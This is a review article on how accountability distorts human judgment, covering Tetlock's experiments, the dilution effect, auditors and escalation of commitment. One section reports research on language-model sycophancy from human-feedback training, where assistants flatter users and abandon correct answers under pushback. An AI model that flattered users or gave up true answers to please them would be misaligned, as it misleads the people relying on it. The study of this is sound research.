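# When accountability backfires: diluted judgment, defensive practice and overcorrection in people and language models

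## What accountability is and how people respond to it

In psychology, accountability is the expectation of having to justify one's judgments or actions to someone who can reward or punish. A surgeon who may have to explain a bad result in court is accountable in this sense, as is an accountant whose files an inspector will read. Such people often take more care than people who answer to nobody. Since the 1970s, however, psychologists have found conditions under which accountable people reason worse. They give weight to irrelevant information, or put more money into a failing project because they chose it themselves. There is now a similar worry about language models, the AI systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these systems partly on human approval, which makes them too ready to agree with users, and training against that tendency could make them reject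 valid corrections.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who has studied accountability since the early 1980s, regards it as a bundle of variables. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) identify these variables as who must answer to whom, for what, under which ground rules, and with what consequences. Changing any of them can change accountability's effect.

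### Audience, timing and standard

People may or may not know what their audience thinks. An intelligence analyst knows which report will please a minister who has argued publicly for a war, but has to guess what objections a committee of strangers will raise.

How people respond also depends on whether they are still forming a judgment when they learn that they will have to justify it. Retrospective accountability, in which people have to justify a decision they have already made, leaves them little to do except defend the decision or admit a mistake.

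Audiences also apply different standards. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, distinguish process accountability, in which the audience judges how someone made a decision whatever its result, from outcome accountability, in which only the result counts. Most organizations mix the two. Outcome accountability punishes people for bad luck and encourages them to manipulate the measure. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of the food company H. J. Heinz, whose division managers received bonuses only if earnings rose on the previous year. The managers produced steady growth by adjusting shipment dates and paying in advance for services, which harmed the company as a whole. Process accountability can become a ritual in which employees follow the approved steps and then point to them when things go badly.

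In laboratory experiments, process accountability tends to produce better judgments than outcome accountability, but Patil and colleagues doubt how far this applies to workplaces. Most experimenters did not tell participants which procedures the evaluator considered good, so participants had to look for one that almost anybody would accept. An employer with a manual tells its staff which procedures to follow. Experimenters also usually promised participants in the process conditions an interview about their reasoning, which may have conveyed respect, whereas in some outcome conditions they offered only a bonus for hitting the target.

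### The social contingency model

By the mid-1980s the experimental findings looked contradictory. Accountable people conformed in some studies, thought harder in others, and defended the views they already held in still others. Tetlock proposed the social contingency model in 1985 to predict when each response should occur. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) tested it in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*.

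Tetlock assumes that people are "cognitive misers", who prefer to make decisions in whichever way takes the least thought. Which way that is depends on the audience and on what they have already said. People who know the audience's views and have not yet taken a position can simply adopt one the audience will like. Tetlock calls this shortcut the acceptability heuristic, and it results in conformity. If they don't know the audience's views, they can't use this shortcut. Their best preparation is then to imagine the objections critics might raise and look for a position that can survive them, which Tetlock calls preemptive self-criticism. People who have already taken a position would seem to lack conviction if they now moved towards the audience. Tetlock predicts that they will instead engage in defensive bolstering, in which they look for reasons why their position was right.

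On this account, people tend to think carefully only when they cannot tell what their audience wants to hear and have no earlier position to defend. They may also combine responses, for example by guessing at an unknown audience's views, moving partway towards them, and still preparing for objections. Conformity can be temporary. In Beck's interview *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (2017), Tetlock describes "elastic-band shifts", in which people adopt the audience's position and return to their own once the audience has gone.

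### The 1989 experiment

The experimenters randomly assigned 325 subjects to eight conditions and asked for their views on four policies then in dispute: affirmative action quotas, tuition at the University of California, a nuclear weapons freeze, and capital punishment. Some subjects answered anonymously, under a code number they chose, and were told that researchers at another institution would analyse the data. The rest expected to explain and justify their opinions to another subject in a tape-recorded conversation. Some of these subjects knew nothing about their partner, while others were told that the partner held consistently liberal or consistently conservative views.

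The order of the tasks also varied. "Thoughts-first" subjects had five minutes to write down their thoughts before they marked their position on three seven-point scales (unfair to fair, foolish to wise, bad to good). "Attitudes-first" subjects marked the scales before writing down their thoughts. All the accountable subjects knew from the start that they would have a conversation. The attitudes-first condition is close to retrospective accountability because these subjects committed themselves before they had reflected, but it differs in that they already expected to have to justify their position.

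The main measure was integrative complexity, which coders scored from 1 to 7 in the written thoughts, though nobody received a 7. It reflects whether a writer sees more than one side of an issue and connects the sides, regardless of which side the writer favours. A subject who only called capital punishment barbaric scored 1. One who felt torn between disgust at some crimes and fear of executing an innocent person scored 3. One who traced the disagreement to the different standpoints of victims and criminals, and then supported the death penalty under stated conditions, scored 5.

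The table gives the mean complexity of the thoughts and the mean position on the attitude scales, where a higher number is more liberal.

| Audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, attitudes first | Position, thoughts first | Position, attitudes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (anonymous) | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
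| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

As the model predicted, self-criticism appeared among subjects who wrote down their thoughts before stating their attitudes and did not know their audience. Their thoughts averaged 2.05 for complexity, significantly more than any other group's. Among subjects who stated their attitudes first, accountability lowered complexity. The anonymous ones had the most complex thoughts, and every kind of audience reduced the score, though the drop for the conservative audience only just reached significance. Commitment alone had no measurable effect, since anonymous subjects' thoughts were about equally complex in either order, so bolstering required both a stated position and an audience. Tetlock and colleagues had expected a private wish for consistency to cause some simplification among anonymous subjects too.

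The conformity results fit the model less well. Thoughts-first subjects shifted towards a partner whose views they knew, whether those views were liberal or conservative, but attitudes-first subjects hardly shifted. If conformity were the automatic shortcut that the model describes, a chance to think first should not have affected it. Tetlock and colleagues concluded that subjects had used that chance to imagine how their partner saw the issues, and had worked some of that view into their own. In support, they found that the shift shrank, but did not disappear, when they controlled for how many liberal and conservative thoughts each subject had listed.

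All of these scores are low. Even the most self-critical group averaged only 2.05, somewhere between seeing one side of an issue and seeing two, so its essays were hardly balanced. The experiment also can't show whether more complex thinking made the self-critical subjects' judgments any more accurate, because there is no agreed right answer on an issue like a nuclear freeze. The subjects leaned left, listing 2.7 times as many liberal thoughts as conservative ones, which probably limited the shift towards the conservative partner.

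### When accountability improves judgment

Other experiments tested whether accountability reduces known errors of judgment, and in some cases it clearly did. In Tetlock's earlier studies, accountable subjects were more willing to revise a first impression when later evidence contradicted it, paid more attention to the situational pressures on other people, and were less overconfident in predicting how others would behave.

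Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this literature in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* to establish when accountability weakens a bias, has no effect on it or makes it worse. Conditions are favourable when people learn that they are accountable before they form an opinion, do not know the audience's views, and believe that the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, cares about how they reach their judgment and has a legitimate reason to ask. An audience that seems illegitimate may provoke people to restate their views more vigorously, or to disengage from the task. Tetlock told Beck that most forms of accountability do not benefit judgment.

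*Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* (Aleksovska et al., 2019) surveyed 266 experiments and found many desirable effects on individual decisions and behaviour. This is compatible with Tetlock's gloomier view, because he was speaking of all the forms that accountability can take, while experimenters, if Patil and colleagues are right, have mostly studied the ambiguous kind that encourages careful thought.

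Some of the benefit extends to professionals. In an experiment from *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* (2022), participants read 18 pieces of evidence about the chief executive of a bankrupt semipublic organization, half of them incriminating, and then estimated the likelihood of mismanagement. In a sample of 85 judges and other legal professionals, those who expected to explain their judgment face to face recalled more of the evidence correctly and made fewer errors. Their reasoning was no more integrated, but the study measured this crudely, by whether participants wrote connected reasoning or a string of bullet points. In two earlier samples, of 86 students and 77 regulators, telling participants in writing that they would be accountable had no effect, apparently because some overlooked the notice.

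*Do the Right Thing* (1999) describes a simulated meeting with the staff of several advertising agencies, in which accountability could lead managers who knew their audience to stress the information their key constituencies would find acceptable over the most accurate information.

Accountability can also change which mistakes people make without making them more accurate. Tetlock and Mellers imagine equally skilled forecasters who must say whether a country is building nuclear weapons. Forecasters who fear blame for missing a weapons programme will report one on weak evidence and wrongly accuse more countries, while those who fear blame for false alarms will hold back and miss more programmes. Pressure from superiors can make the cautious forecasters report more programmes, but unless it also improves the analysis or the information, it only replaces missed programmes with false accusations.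 Overcorrection occurs when such pressure is so blunt that the opposite error appears.

### Language models and the origin of sycophancy

Tetlock and Mellers warn that analysts who depend entirely on politicians' approval may become sycophants. AI researchers use "sycophancy" for a language model's tendency to agree with or please the user beyond what the evidence supports, and they usually trace it, too, to an audience that gives rewards.

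A language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. Developers then usually train it on examples of good answers, followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. The developers use many such choices to build a preference model, a separate system that scores answers by how much people are expected to like them. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Some developers also replace some of the human ratings with AI-generated ones. Either way, the score is a proxy for quality, and a systematic weakness in the ratings can pass into the finished assistant.

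A language model that agrees with a user only partly resembles the subjects who conformed in the 1989 study. Like their audience, a user who states an opinion has known views and may approve of agreement. But the model can agree without expecting to have to justify its answer, because training makes the kinds of answers that scored well more frequent.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for the source of sycophancy in human ratings. They first showed that it was common among five assistants of the time, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave warmer feedback on a text if the user claimed to like it, and often dropped correct answers when the user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. These models are long out of date, so the figures are historical.

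To find out what raters reward, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from a collection of human comparisons and had GPT-4 mark how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, among them truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if answer A shows more of a feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if they do not differ. Each α is the weight of that feature in raters' choices, and the function σ turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as well as a large preference model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. Its effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability by more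 than about six percentage points. Raters also favored truthful answers.

In a further test, Sharma and colleagues took 266 misconceptions and compared persuasive answers that endorsed the user's mistake with answers that corrected it. The preference model behind Claude 2 scored the persuasive endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. Human raters, who had no internet access, also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, so they cannot have chosen the false answers because they liked hearing their own opinions. More probably, they could not always tell a well-written falsehood from the truth, and developers cannot fix that just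 by collecting more ratings of the same kind.

The ratings are only part of the explanation. When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 preference model to pick the best of up to 32 sampled answers, the chosen answers deferred less to users' mistaken suggestions. But the model's feedback on users' texts became more sycophantic during reinforcement learning. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, which suggests that earlier stages of training are another source.

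## Giving weight to irrelevant evidence

People who expect to explain a judgment have a reason to use all the information they have, since a questioner may ask about any of it. This makes their work thorough if every fact bears on the question. If some facts do not, people may try to find a use for them anyway, and can end up less sure of a conclusion that the rest of the evidence supports. Psychologists call this the dilution effect, in which adding irrelevant information to relevant information weakens a justified prediction. They call evidence diagnostic if it should change the probability of the conclusion, and nondiagnostic otherwise.

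### How averaging dilutes a prediction

Suppose that half the students on a course pass the final exam, and a teacher wants to predict whether one of them will. This student has worked through all the practice papers. Students who pass are four times as likely to have done so as students who fail, so the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, multiplies the odds by this ratio:

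odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio = 1 × 4 = 4

Odds of 4 to 1 equal a probability of 80%. The teacher then hears that the student keeps three houseplants. Students who pass and those who fail are equally likely to keep three houseplants, so this fact has a likelihood ratio of 1. The odds stay at 4 to 1, and the teacher should still say 80%.

Another teacher might average the two pieces of evidence instead. The practice papers point to 80%. The houseplants seem to point to 50%, since on their own they would leave the chances even, so the teacher settles on 65%. But 65% means odds of only about 1.9 to 1, which would be right if houseplants were more than twice as common among students who fail. The teacher has in effect counted a neutral fact as evidence against the student. A second neutral fact would bring the average down to 60%.

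Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley named the effect in 1981. Perry (2015) describes their experiments in *A Reexamination of the Dilution of Auditor Misstatement Risk Assessments*. Participants predicted how much electric shock a person would tolerate, or how many films the person had gone to see. Their predictions were less extreme when irrelevant facts accompanied the relevant ones. When participants judged whether someone was likely to be a child abuser, their predictions weakened further as the experimenters added more irrelevant facts.

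To explain this, Nisbett and colleagues proposed that people predict an outcome by judging how closely a person resembles their picture of someone with that outcome, a shortcut psychologists call the representativeness heuristic. Features that aren't part of the picture reduce the resemblance. A student who studies three hours a week looks much like the typical student with poor grades. If the same student also plays tennis and keeps houseplants, the resemblance is weaker, although neither has anything to do with grades.

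### Students who expected an interview

Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, tested whether accountability worsens dilution. They suspected that the complex thinking that had protected accountable people from other biases would harm their judgment when only one or two of the available facts mattered.

The experimenters asked 160 undergraduates to make predictions about two people. They had to estimate the grade point average (the American summary of a student's marks, with a maximum of 4.0) of Robert, a student, and rate from 1 to 11 how likely David, a psychotherapy patient, was to be a child abuser. The experimenters told them that they might or might not find the information about each person useful. If they found none of it useful, they should give Robert the university average of about 3.0 and David the midpoint of 6, which meant that he was no more or less likely than anyone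 else to be an abuser.

Every student received some diagnostic evidence. Robert studied either 31 hours a week or 3. David either had violent sadomasochistic fantasies and a serious drinking problem, or wanted to adopt a second child and did volunteer work at a local school. The experimenters then varied what came with it:

- **Nothing further.**
- **Irrelevant facts.** Robert played tennis or racquetball three or four times a month, called himself cheerful, and had never dated one person for longer than two months. David had an IQ of 110, had hurt his back skiing, and liked to tell jokes.
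- **Supporting evidence.** The Robert who studied 31 hours also found most of his courses extremely interesting. The David with violent fantasies had no friends, and his stepfather had sexually assaulted him.
- **Contradictory evidence.** The Robert who studied 31 hours found most of his courses boring and disliked intellectual activities.

The experimenters chose these items through pretests. Forty-five other students rated about fifty facts for each task, and an item counted as irrelevant only if at least 80% of them called it worthless for the prediction. Another 15 students confirmed that the irrelevant items were still uninformative when they appeared together. The experimenters then asked a final group of 40 whether a fact such as playing tennis suggested an average student, which would be a real reason to predict an average grade. More than 80% said it did not.

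Before reading anything, half the students heard that their answers would be confidential and that even the experimenter could not trace them. The other half learned that they would later be interviewed about the types of information people use to form impressions of others, and signed a form allowing the researchers to tape the interview. These students did not know the interviewer's views and had not yet taken a position, so the social contingency model predicts that they would think self-critically. All the students then had five minutes to write down their thoughts about each person before making the prediction.

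The table shows the average distance between the predictions and the neutral answer (3.0 for Robert and 6 for David), so a larger number means a more extreme prediction. It combines predictions above and below the neutral answer because the two sets were almost mirror images.

| Added to the diagnostic evidence | Grades, not accountable | Grades, accountable | Child abuse, not accountable | Child abuse, accountable |
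|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.58 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| Irrelevant facts | 0.32 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| Contradictory evidence | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Supporting evidence | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |

Irrelevant facts moved the students' grade predictions closer to the average. Among students who were not accountable, the distance from the average fell by a little under half, from 0.58 to 0.32. Among accountable students, it fell by more than four-fifths, from 0.62 to 0.11. Accountable students who knew only the study hours predicted roughly 3.6 for Robert if he studied 31 hours and 2.4 if he studied 3. When the description also mentioned tennis and cheerfulness, the predictions were roughly 3.1 and 2.9, so the study hours made almost no difference. The predictions about David followed the same pattern. Accountability increased dilution by a statistically significant amount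 in both scenarios, but neither result was far above the threshold, and each figure in the table comes from only 20 students.

Robert and David were fictional, so nobody can say which predictions were more accurate. Study hours alone may not justify a forecast of 3.6, and for real students the diluted forecast might have been more accurate. The experiment can show only that students were inconsistent, because they gave up most of what they had inferred from the study hours after learning things that have no bearing on grades.

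### Overuse of information or caution

Accountable students were willing to make extreme predictions when the evidence justified them. With diagnostic evidence alone, their predictions were slightly more extreme than those of unaccountable students. With supporting evidence they went further still, reaching 3.65 from the midpoint for David against 2.65 among unaccountable students, a significant difference. For Robert the figures were 0.78 and 0.67. These results count against the simpler explanation that people avoid extreme predictions when they have to defend them, which would have brought accountable students' predictions closer to neutral throughout the table.

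So accountable students responded more strongly to nearly everything the experimenters added, but were no better at telling which additions should change their predictions. Those who read that Robert played tennis made predictions 0.11 from the average, and those who read that his interests contradicted his study hours made predictions 0.08 from it. Unaccountable students distinguished better between irrelevant and contradictory facts, especially with David. They kept a good part of their original prediction for him when the added facts were irrelevant (1.45) and abandoned it when the facts were contradictory (0.15).

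The students' written thoughts give some idea of what went wrong. One accountable student took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability that would hurt his grades. Another thought his cheerfulness showed superficiality. A third inferred from the tennis that he had plenty of energy and would do well. But reading too much into a detail does not necessarily make a prediction more moderate. Plenty of energy is a reason to raise a low forecast, but also to raise the already high forecast for a Robert who studies 31 hours. Tetlock and Boettger's explanation for the movement towards the middle is that the more details the students worked into their picture of Robert, the less he resembled a typical high or low achiever.

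They also tried to show statistically that complex thinking caused the extra dilution. Coders scored the written thoughts for integrative complexity, as in the experiment on political attitudes. Among students who had read irrelevant facts about Robert, those who were accountable averaged 2.10 and the others 1.50. This gap did not appear when students had only the diagnostic evidence, presumably because a single fact about study hours leaves little room for complex thought. When the added facts were irrelevant, students with more complex thoughts made more moderate predictions (a correlation of −0.46 in both scenarios). When the added facts were supporting evidence, they tended to make more extreme ones.

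Complex thinking may partly explain why accountability increased dilution, but the experiment leaves room for other causes. Among students who had read irrelevant facts, the correlation between being accountable and making an extreme prediction went from −0.36 to −0.21 for Robert, and from −0.35 to −0.23 for David, once Tetlock and Boettger controlled for complexity. More than half of the effect therefore remained. In a separate analysis that held complexity constant, accountability still increased dilution significantly for Robert, but the result for David narrowly missed significance. Complexity also had no clear connection with the predictions of unaccountable students, who still showed dilution, so ordinary dilution must have some other source. The evidence on complexity is also limited because the experimenters did not assign anybody to think in a complex way, and only one of the two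 coders was unaware of the hypotheses, although the two agreed closely.

### Was it reasonable to assume the facts were relevant?

People in conversation expect each other to say things that are relevant to the subject, and the philosopher Paul Grice treated this as one of the rules that make conversation possible. A student who reads in an experimenter's description that Robert plays tennis may reasonably suppose that the experimenter mentioned it for a reason. If that explains dilution, it is not a failure of reasoning, because the students trusted a source that would normally deserve trust and the experimenter broke the rule.

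Tetlock and Boettger raised this objection themselves, and it is especially strong for their accountable students. These students expected an interview about the information people use, so they had good reason to think the interviewer wanted them to have used all of it. The warning that the information might not be useful should have weakened this assumption but may not have removed it. Tetlock and Boettger also predicted that dilution would disappear if the added facts were so remote that even a determined reader could not use them, such as a report of methane storms on Jupiter.

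In 1996 Tetlock, Lerner and Boettger returned to the question in "Judgmental bias, conversational convention, or a bit of both?" Later researchers have disagreed. In *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, Igou and Bless (2005) gave participants positive or negative information about a product, with or without irrelevant details. The details diluted participants' judgments, but the effect disappeared when the experimenters warned people beforehand that some of the information might not be relevant, as we would expect if people had been relying on the rules of conversation.

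In *Separating the wheat from the chaff*, by contrast, Kemmelmeier (2004) had found across three experiments with 259 participants that explicit instructions to distinguish diagnostic from nondiagnostic information did not reduce dilution. Dilution disappeared only when participants actively removed the irrelevant items before making their judgment. If people used irrelevant facts because they believed them to be relevant, sorting the facts should have been enough. The similarity account fits better, because a person who knows that tennis has nothing to do with grades can still have a tennis player in mind when judging what sort of student Robert is.

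Kemmelmeier (2007), in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?*, reanalysed Igou and Bless's data and found at best weak support for their explanation. Neither a new experiment with 224 people nor a meta-analysis of the available studies supported it. In the experiment, only people with a high personal need for structure, who like situations to be clear and orderly, showed dilution. Igou (2007), in *Additional thoughts on conversational and motivational sources of the dilution effect*, defended the original result and pointed to limits in Kemmelmeier's alternative. Kemmelmeier replied the same year in *Is Diagnostic Evidence on the Dilution Effect Weakened*, rejecting these objections but accepting that nobody had yet established how people's motivation to think about the evidence affects dilution. That question matters here because accountability can provide that motivation.

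Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017), in *The dilution effect*, tried to present evidence as coming from someone other than the experimenter. Participants read a shortened version of a Paris court case in which a man called Siem was accused of an assault that led to the victim's death. They estimated the probability of his guilt, read further statements, and estimated it again. The diagnostic statement was that Siem had repeatedly threatened the victim in a dispute about drugs, and the irrelevant one was that he walked with long strides and liked bright clothes. Some participants read these statements as additions to the police enquiry and others as the testimony of named witnesses.

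Among the 185 people in the analysis, the threats alone raised the estimate of guilt by about 9 points without witnesses and 7 with them. When the remarks about Siem's walk and clothes followed the threats, the estimate rose by only 5 points without witnesses and fell by 1 with them. The overall difference was significant, and Madsen and colleagues conclude that dilution does not depend on conversation with an experimenter, but two features of the study weaken their evidence. Without witnesses, both groups finished at almost the same estimate, 70% and 69%, and differed mainly in their estimates before reading any of the statements. With witnesses, the irrelevant testimony always came from an unreliable witness, a drug addict with a serious personality disorder, and some participants may have responded to her rather than to what she said.

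A second study with 100 people supports this suspicion. Participants estimated how convinced a jury would be. When a trusted social worker reported the threats and the unreliable witness added the irrelevant remarks, the estimate fell from 72% to 64%. When the witnesses swapped roles, there was no dilution. One participant suggested that the prosecution would lose credibility by calling somebody who had nothing substantial to say. A juror who thinks this way may be drawing a sound inference about the strength of the prosecution's case.

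The conversational objection probably explains only some of the dilution. Tetlock and Boettger's students showed the effect even though the experimenters had told them that the information might be useless, and Kemmelmeier's participants showed it after being instructed to sort the facts. In Igou and Bless's study, however, one clear warning was enough to prevent it. Kemmelmeier's result suggests removing irrelevant material from a file before giving it to an accountable decision-maker, since a warning that it is there may not help.

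### Attempts to repeat the result

The dilution effect may not even exist in grade predictions. Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022) ran a preregistered replication, reported in *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*. They gave 796 participants information that indicated a high or a low grade point average, either alone or with irrelevant facts, such as that the student considered himself cheerful. They also varied the particular facts so that the result would not depend on a few unusual items. They found no evidence of dilution.

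This was nearly the same task that Tetlock and Boettger used when they found dilution among unaccountable students, but they compared only 20 people with 20 others. The much larger study deserves more weight, and it suggests that the 1989 estimate of ordinary dilution was too high. Small experiments that reach significance often overstate effects. The larger study does not directly contradict the finding about accountability, though, because Highhouse and colleagues studied the basic effect. It remains possible that people ignore irrelevant facts unless they expect to be questioned.

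No one appears to have directly replicated the accountability result. The best-known evidence that accountability magnifies dilution is a single 1980s experiment with students, and half of it used a task in which dilution itself has since failed to appear. The closest other tests come from accounting.

### Auditors

Auditors judging whether a company's accounts are fraudulent have to read a great deal that has no bearing on fraud. Hackenbrack (1992), in *Implications of Seemingly Irrelevant Evidence in Audit Judgment*, was the first to look for dilution in auditing. As Perry describes the study, auditors read a case and estimated how much the risk of fraud had changed, and they also rated the diagnostic developments separately. They reported smaller changes when irrelevant work papers accompanied the diagnostic evidence. When the evidence pointed to a rising risk, irrelevant information diluted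 their judgments more if it was favourable or unfavourable to the company than if it was neutral.

Hoffman and Patton (1997), in *Accountability, the dilution effect, and conservatism in auditors' fraud judgments*, then added accountability. Each auditor estimated the risk of fraud in six cases. Some expected to remain anonymous, while others knew they might have to defend their answers to a panel of experienced auditors. Both groups gave lower estimates when a case included irrelevant information, and, by Perry's account, the accountable auditors showed no more dilution than the anonymous ones. Accountability did raise their estimates of fraud risk. This looks like a kind of caution that Tetlock and Boettger did not find in their students, and it has an obvious motive, since an auditor who misses a fraud has much more to explain than one who suspects an honest client.

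Glover (1997), in *The influence of time pressure and accountability on auditors' processing*, predicted that accountability would increase dilution but found no significant effect. Time pressure reduced dilution, and Glover inferred that auditors who were short of time had filtered out the less useful information. If so, having time to consider everything contributes to dilution, which fits Tetlock and Boettger's explanation even though the study did not reproduce their main finding.

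It is unclear why accountability had no effect on dilution in either study. One possibility is that auditors, whose work is routinely reviewed by senior colleagues, keep their habit of documenting and using everything even when an experiment promises them anonymity. A later study of internal auditors, *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence* (Favere-Marchesi and Pincus, 2006), found that accountability did affect both how often dilution occurred and how large it was. The level to which the auditors had to report made no significant difference. Together, the three studies do not establish that holding auditors accountable increases dilution.

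There is better evidence that auditors dilute their judgments at all, though experience seems to protect them. Shelton (1999), in *The Effect of Experience on the Use of Irrelevant Evidence*, asked auditors whether a company could stay in business. Irrelevant information diluted the judgments of audit seniors, who are fairly junior, but not significantly those of managers and partners. Perry found dilution in a later questionnaire answered by 149 auditors and other accounting professionals. After reading irrelevant details, they lowered their risk assessments for high-risk clients and raised them for low-risk clients. Excerpts from the official auditing standards, meant to direct their attention to the relevant facts, did not consistently help.

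The checklists that firms use to keep auditors from overlooking warning signs of fraud can lead them to give more weight to irrelevant information. In *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*, Wood asked 140 audit seniors from the largest accounting firms to assess a fictitious publisher of college textbooks. Those who used such a checklist lowered their estimates of fraud more in response to irrelevant information than those who didn't. Wood's explanation is that the checklist describes a typical fraudulent company, so auditors comparing a client with that description may take any detail that doesn't fit, such as the number of paid holidays, as a sign of honesty.

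Auditors may give less weight to irrelevant evidence if they express their estimates as frequencies instead of probabilities. In *Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors’ Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode*, Eilifsen, Kochetova and Messier (2017) found in two experiments that this change reduced dilution but did not eliminate it. The reduction was greatest when the irrelevant information was favourable to the client, which is useful because a manager committing fraud has reason to supply a lot of such information. While preparing their materials, they also asked seven experienced audit managers to rate 41 fraud-related factors, and the managers did not always agree on which ones were diagnostic. When an auditor gives weight to a doubtful fact, colleagues may therefore not recognise it as a mistake.

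### Advertising staff with different audiences

Auditors and students in these experiments had to guess what their questioners would consider relevant. Participants in the simulated advertising meeting of *Do the Right Thing* had a better idea of what their questioners would consider relevant. They each gave a private opinion of 12 advertisements, then received research data and predicted how much consumers would like each one. The experimenters varied how diagnostic the research was and whether participants expected to justify their predictions, and calculated how much weight each person gave to the research and to their private opinion.

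Accountability made staff in research and account services, whose superiors tend to favour numbers and analysis, rely more on the research. It made creative staff, whose superiors tend to value empathy and personal judgment, rely on it less. Accountability could therefore change how much influence research had without any change in its quality, and could increase disagreement when the two departments met.

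Unlike Tetlock and Boettger's students, accountable participants distinguished somewhat between useful and less useful evidence. They paid close attention to the research, and when it had little diagnostic value they gave more weight to their own judgment. But accountability also made them more confident in their predictions, whether or not they were accurate, while the accountable students in 1989 had become slightly less confident.

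## Defending past decisions, and whether judging the process helps

The students and auditors in the dilution experiments had not yet committed to an answer when they learned that somebody might question them. Managers more often have to justify a decision they made long ago, when the results are already disappointing. This is retrospective accountability, and the social contingency model predicts that it will lead to defensive bolstering. A manager who controls a budget can also defend their own failing decision by putting more resources into it, which psychologists call escalation of commitment.

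### How a failing decision attracts more money

Suppose that a manager persuades her company to spend $10 million on a new product, which then sells badly. The board asks her to justify the decision. She can close the product down, or she can ask for another $2 million to relaunch it, which would have a 20% chance of bringing in $5 million. The company should compare what it would spend from now on with what it could expect to get back:

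expected gain from the relaunch = 0.2 × $5 million − $2 million = −$1 million

The original $10 million is not part of this calculation, because the company has lost it whatever happens next. Economists call such spending a sunk cost. The company should stop, no matter who chose the product.

The manager also has to consider that if she closes the product down, she must admit to the board now that she was wrong. Relaunching it at the company's expense lets her put off that admission for a year, with a one in five chance of never having to make it. But if the relaunch fails, she will have to defend two bad decisions to the board instead of one.

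Persisting can be the right decision. If the relaunch had a 50% chance of success, the company could expect to gain half a million dollars from it, and the manager may know more about its chances than the board does. Researchers therefore cannot identify escalation from persistence alone. They usually compare people who made the original choice with people who inherited it and see the same figures.

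### Staw's experiments

"Knee-deep in the big muddy" (1976), by the organizational psychologist Barry Staw, tested whether people invest more in a failing choice when they made it themselves. Participants imagined that they were responsible for investments at a company with falling income, which could afford to develop either its consumer products or its industrial products. Some chose between the two and wrote a brief justification, while others read that somebody else had chosen. Everyone then saw five years of results. For half of the participants, the chosen products had become profitable while the others still lost money, and for the rest it was the other way round. Finally, participants divided $20 million between the two. When the chosen products had failed, participants who had chosen them gave them far more money than participants who had inherited the choice.

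Fox and Staw (1979) added a threatening audience in "The trapped administrator". Participants played administrators whose policy was going badly, and those with an insecure job and a sceptical board were the most committed to it. Like the manager with the unsuccessful product, they had the most to lose by admitting that their critics were right.

In "Deescalation strategies", Simonson and Staw (1992) then compared several ways of getting people to cut their losses. Participants who expected to be judged on how they reached their decision put less into a losing product, while those who expected to be judged on the result tended to put in more. Simonson and Staw suggested that process accountability makes people more vigilant, but they did not measure how their participants thought, as Moser, Wolff and Soucek point out in *Process Accountability as a De-Escalation Technique*. The 1992 finding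 became a standard argument for judging managers on their reasoning instead of their results.

### Attempts to repeat the findings

The remedy failed in its only recorded replication. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021) followed Simonson and Staw's materials and procedure as closely as they could and found no effect of either process or outcome accountability. A second experiment, with more participants and a stronger form of accountability, also found no effect. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt. An earlier experiment had also suggested that accountability reduces loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, but Schulz-Hardt and Rollwage (2023), in *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse*, report two experiments in which neither kind of accountability affected it.

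Attempts to replicate Staw's original experiment have had mixed results. In *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Economics and Business Review, 2021), Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers gave a Polish translation of Staw's story to 365 people, about one and a half times as many as Staw tested. Participants gave more money to whichever products were doing well. Whether they had made the original choice themselves had no measurable effect, and there was no sign that it mattered more after bad news, although Staw had found that it did. The participants had no money at stake and might not have cared about the task, but only 11% of them took the easy option of splitting the budget equally.

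Białek and colleagues made one change to the procedure. They left out the written justification, because Staw's hypothesis concerned responsibility and they thought that writing might improve participants' memory of the case. The justification may have been the most important part of the procedure for understanding accountability. In the 1989 experiment on political attitudes, people simplified their thinking only when they had both taken a position and expected an audience. The Polish result is good evidence that making a choice is not enough to cause escalation, but it doesn't show what happens when people have had to give reasons for the choice.

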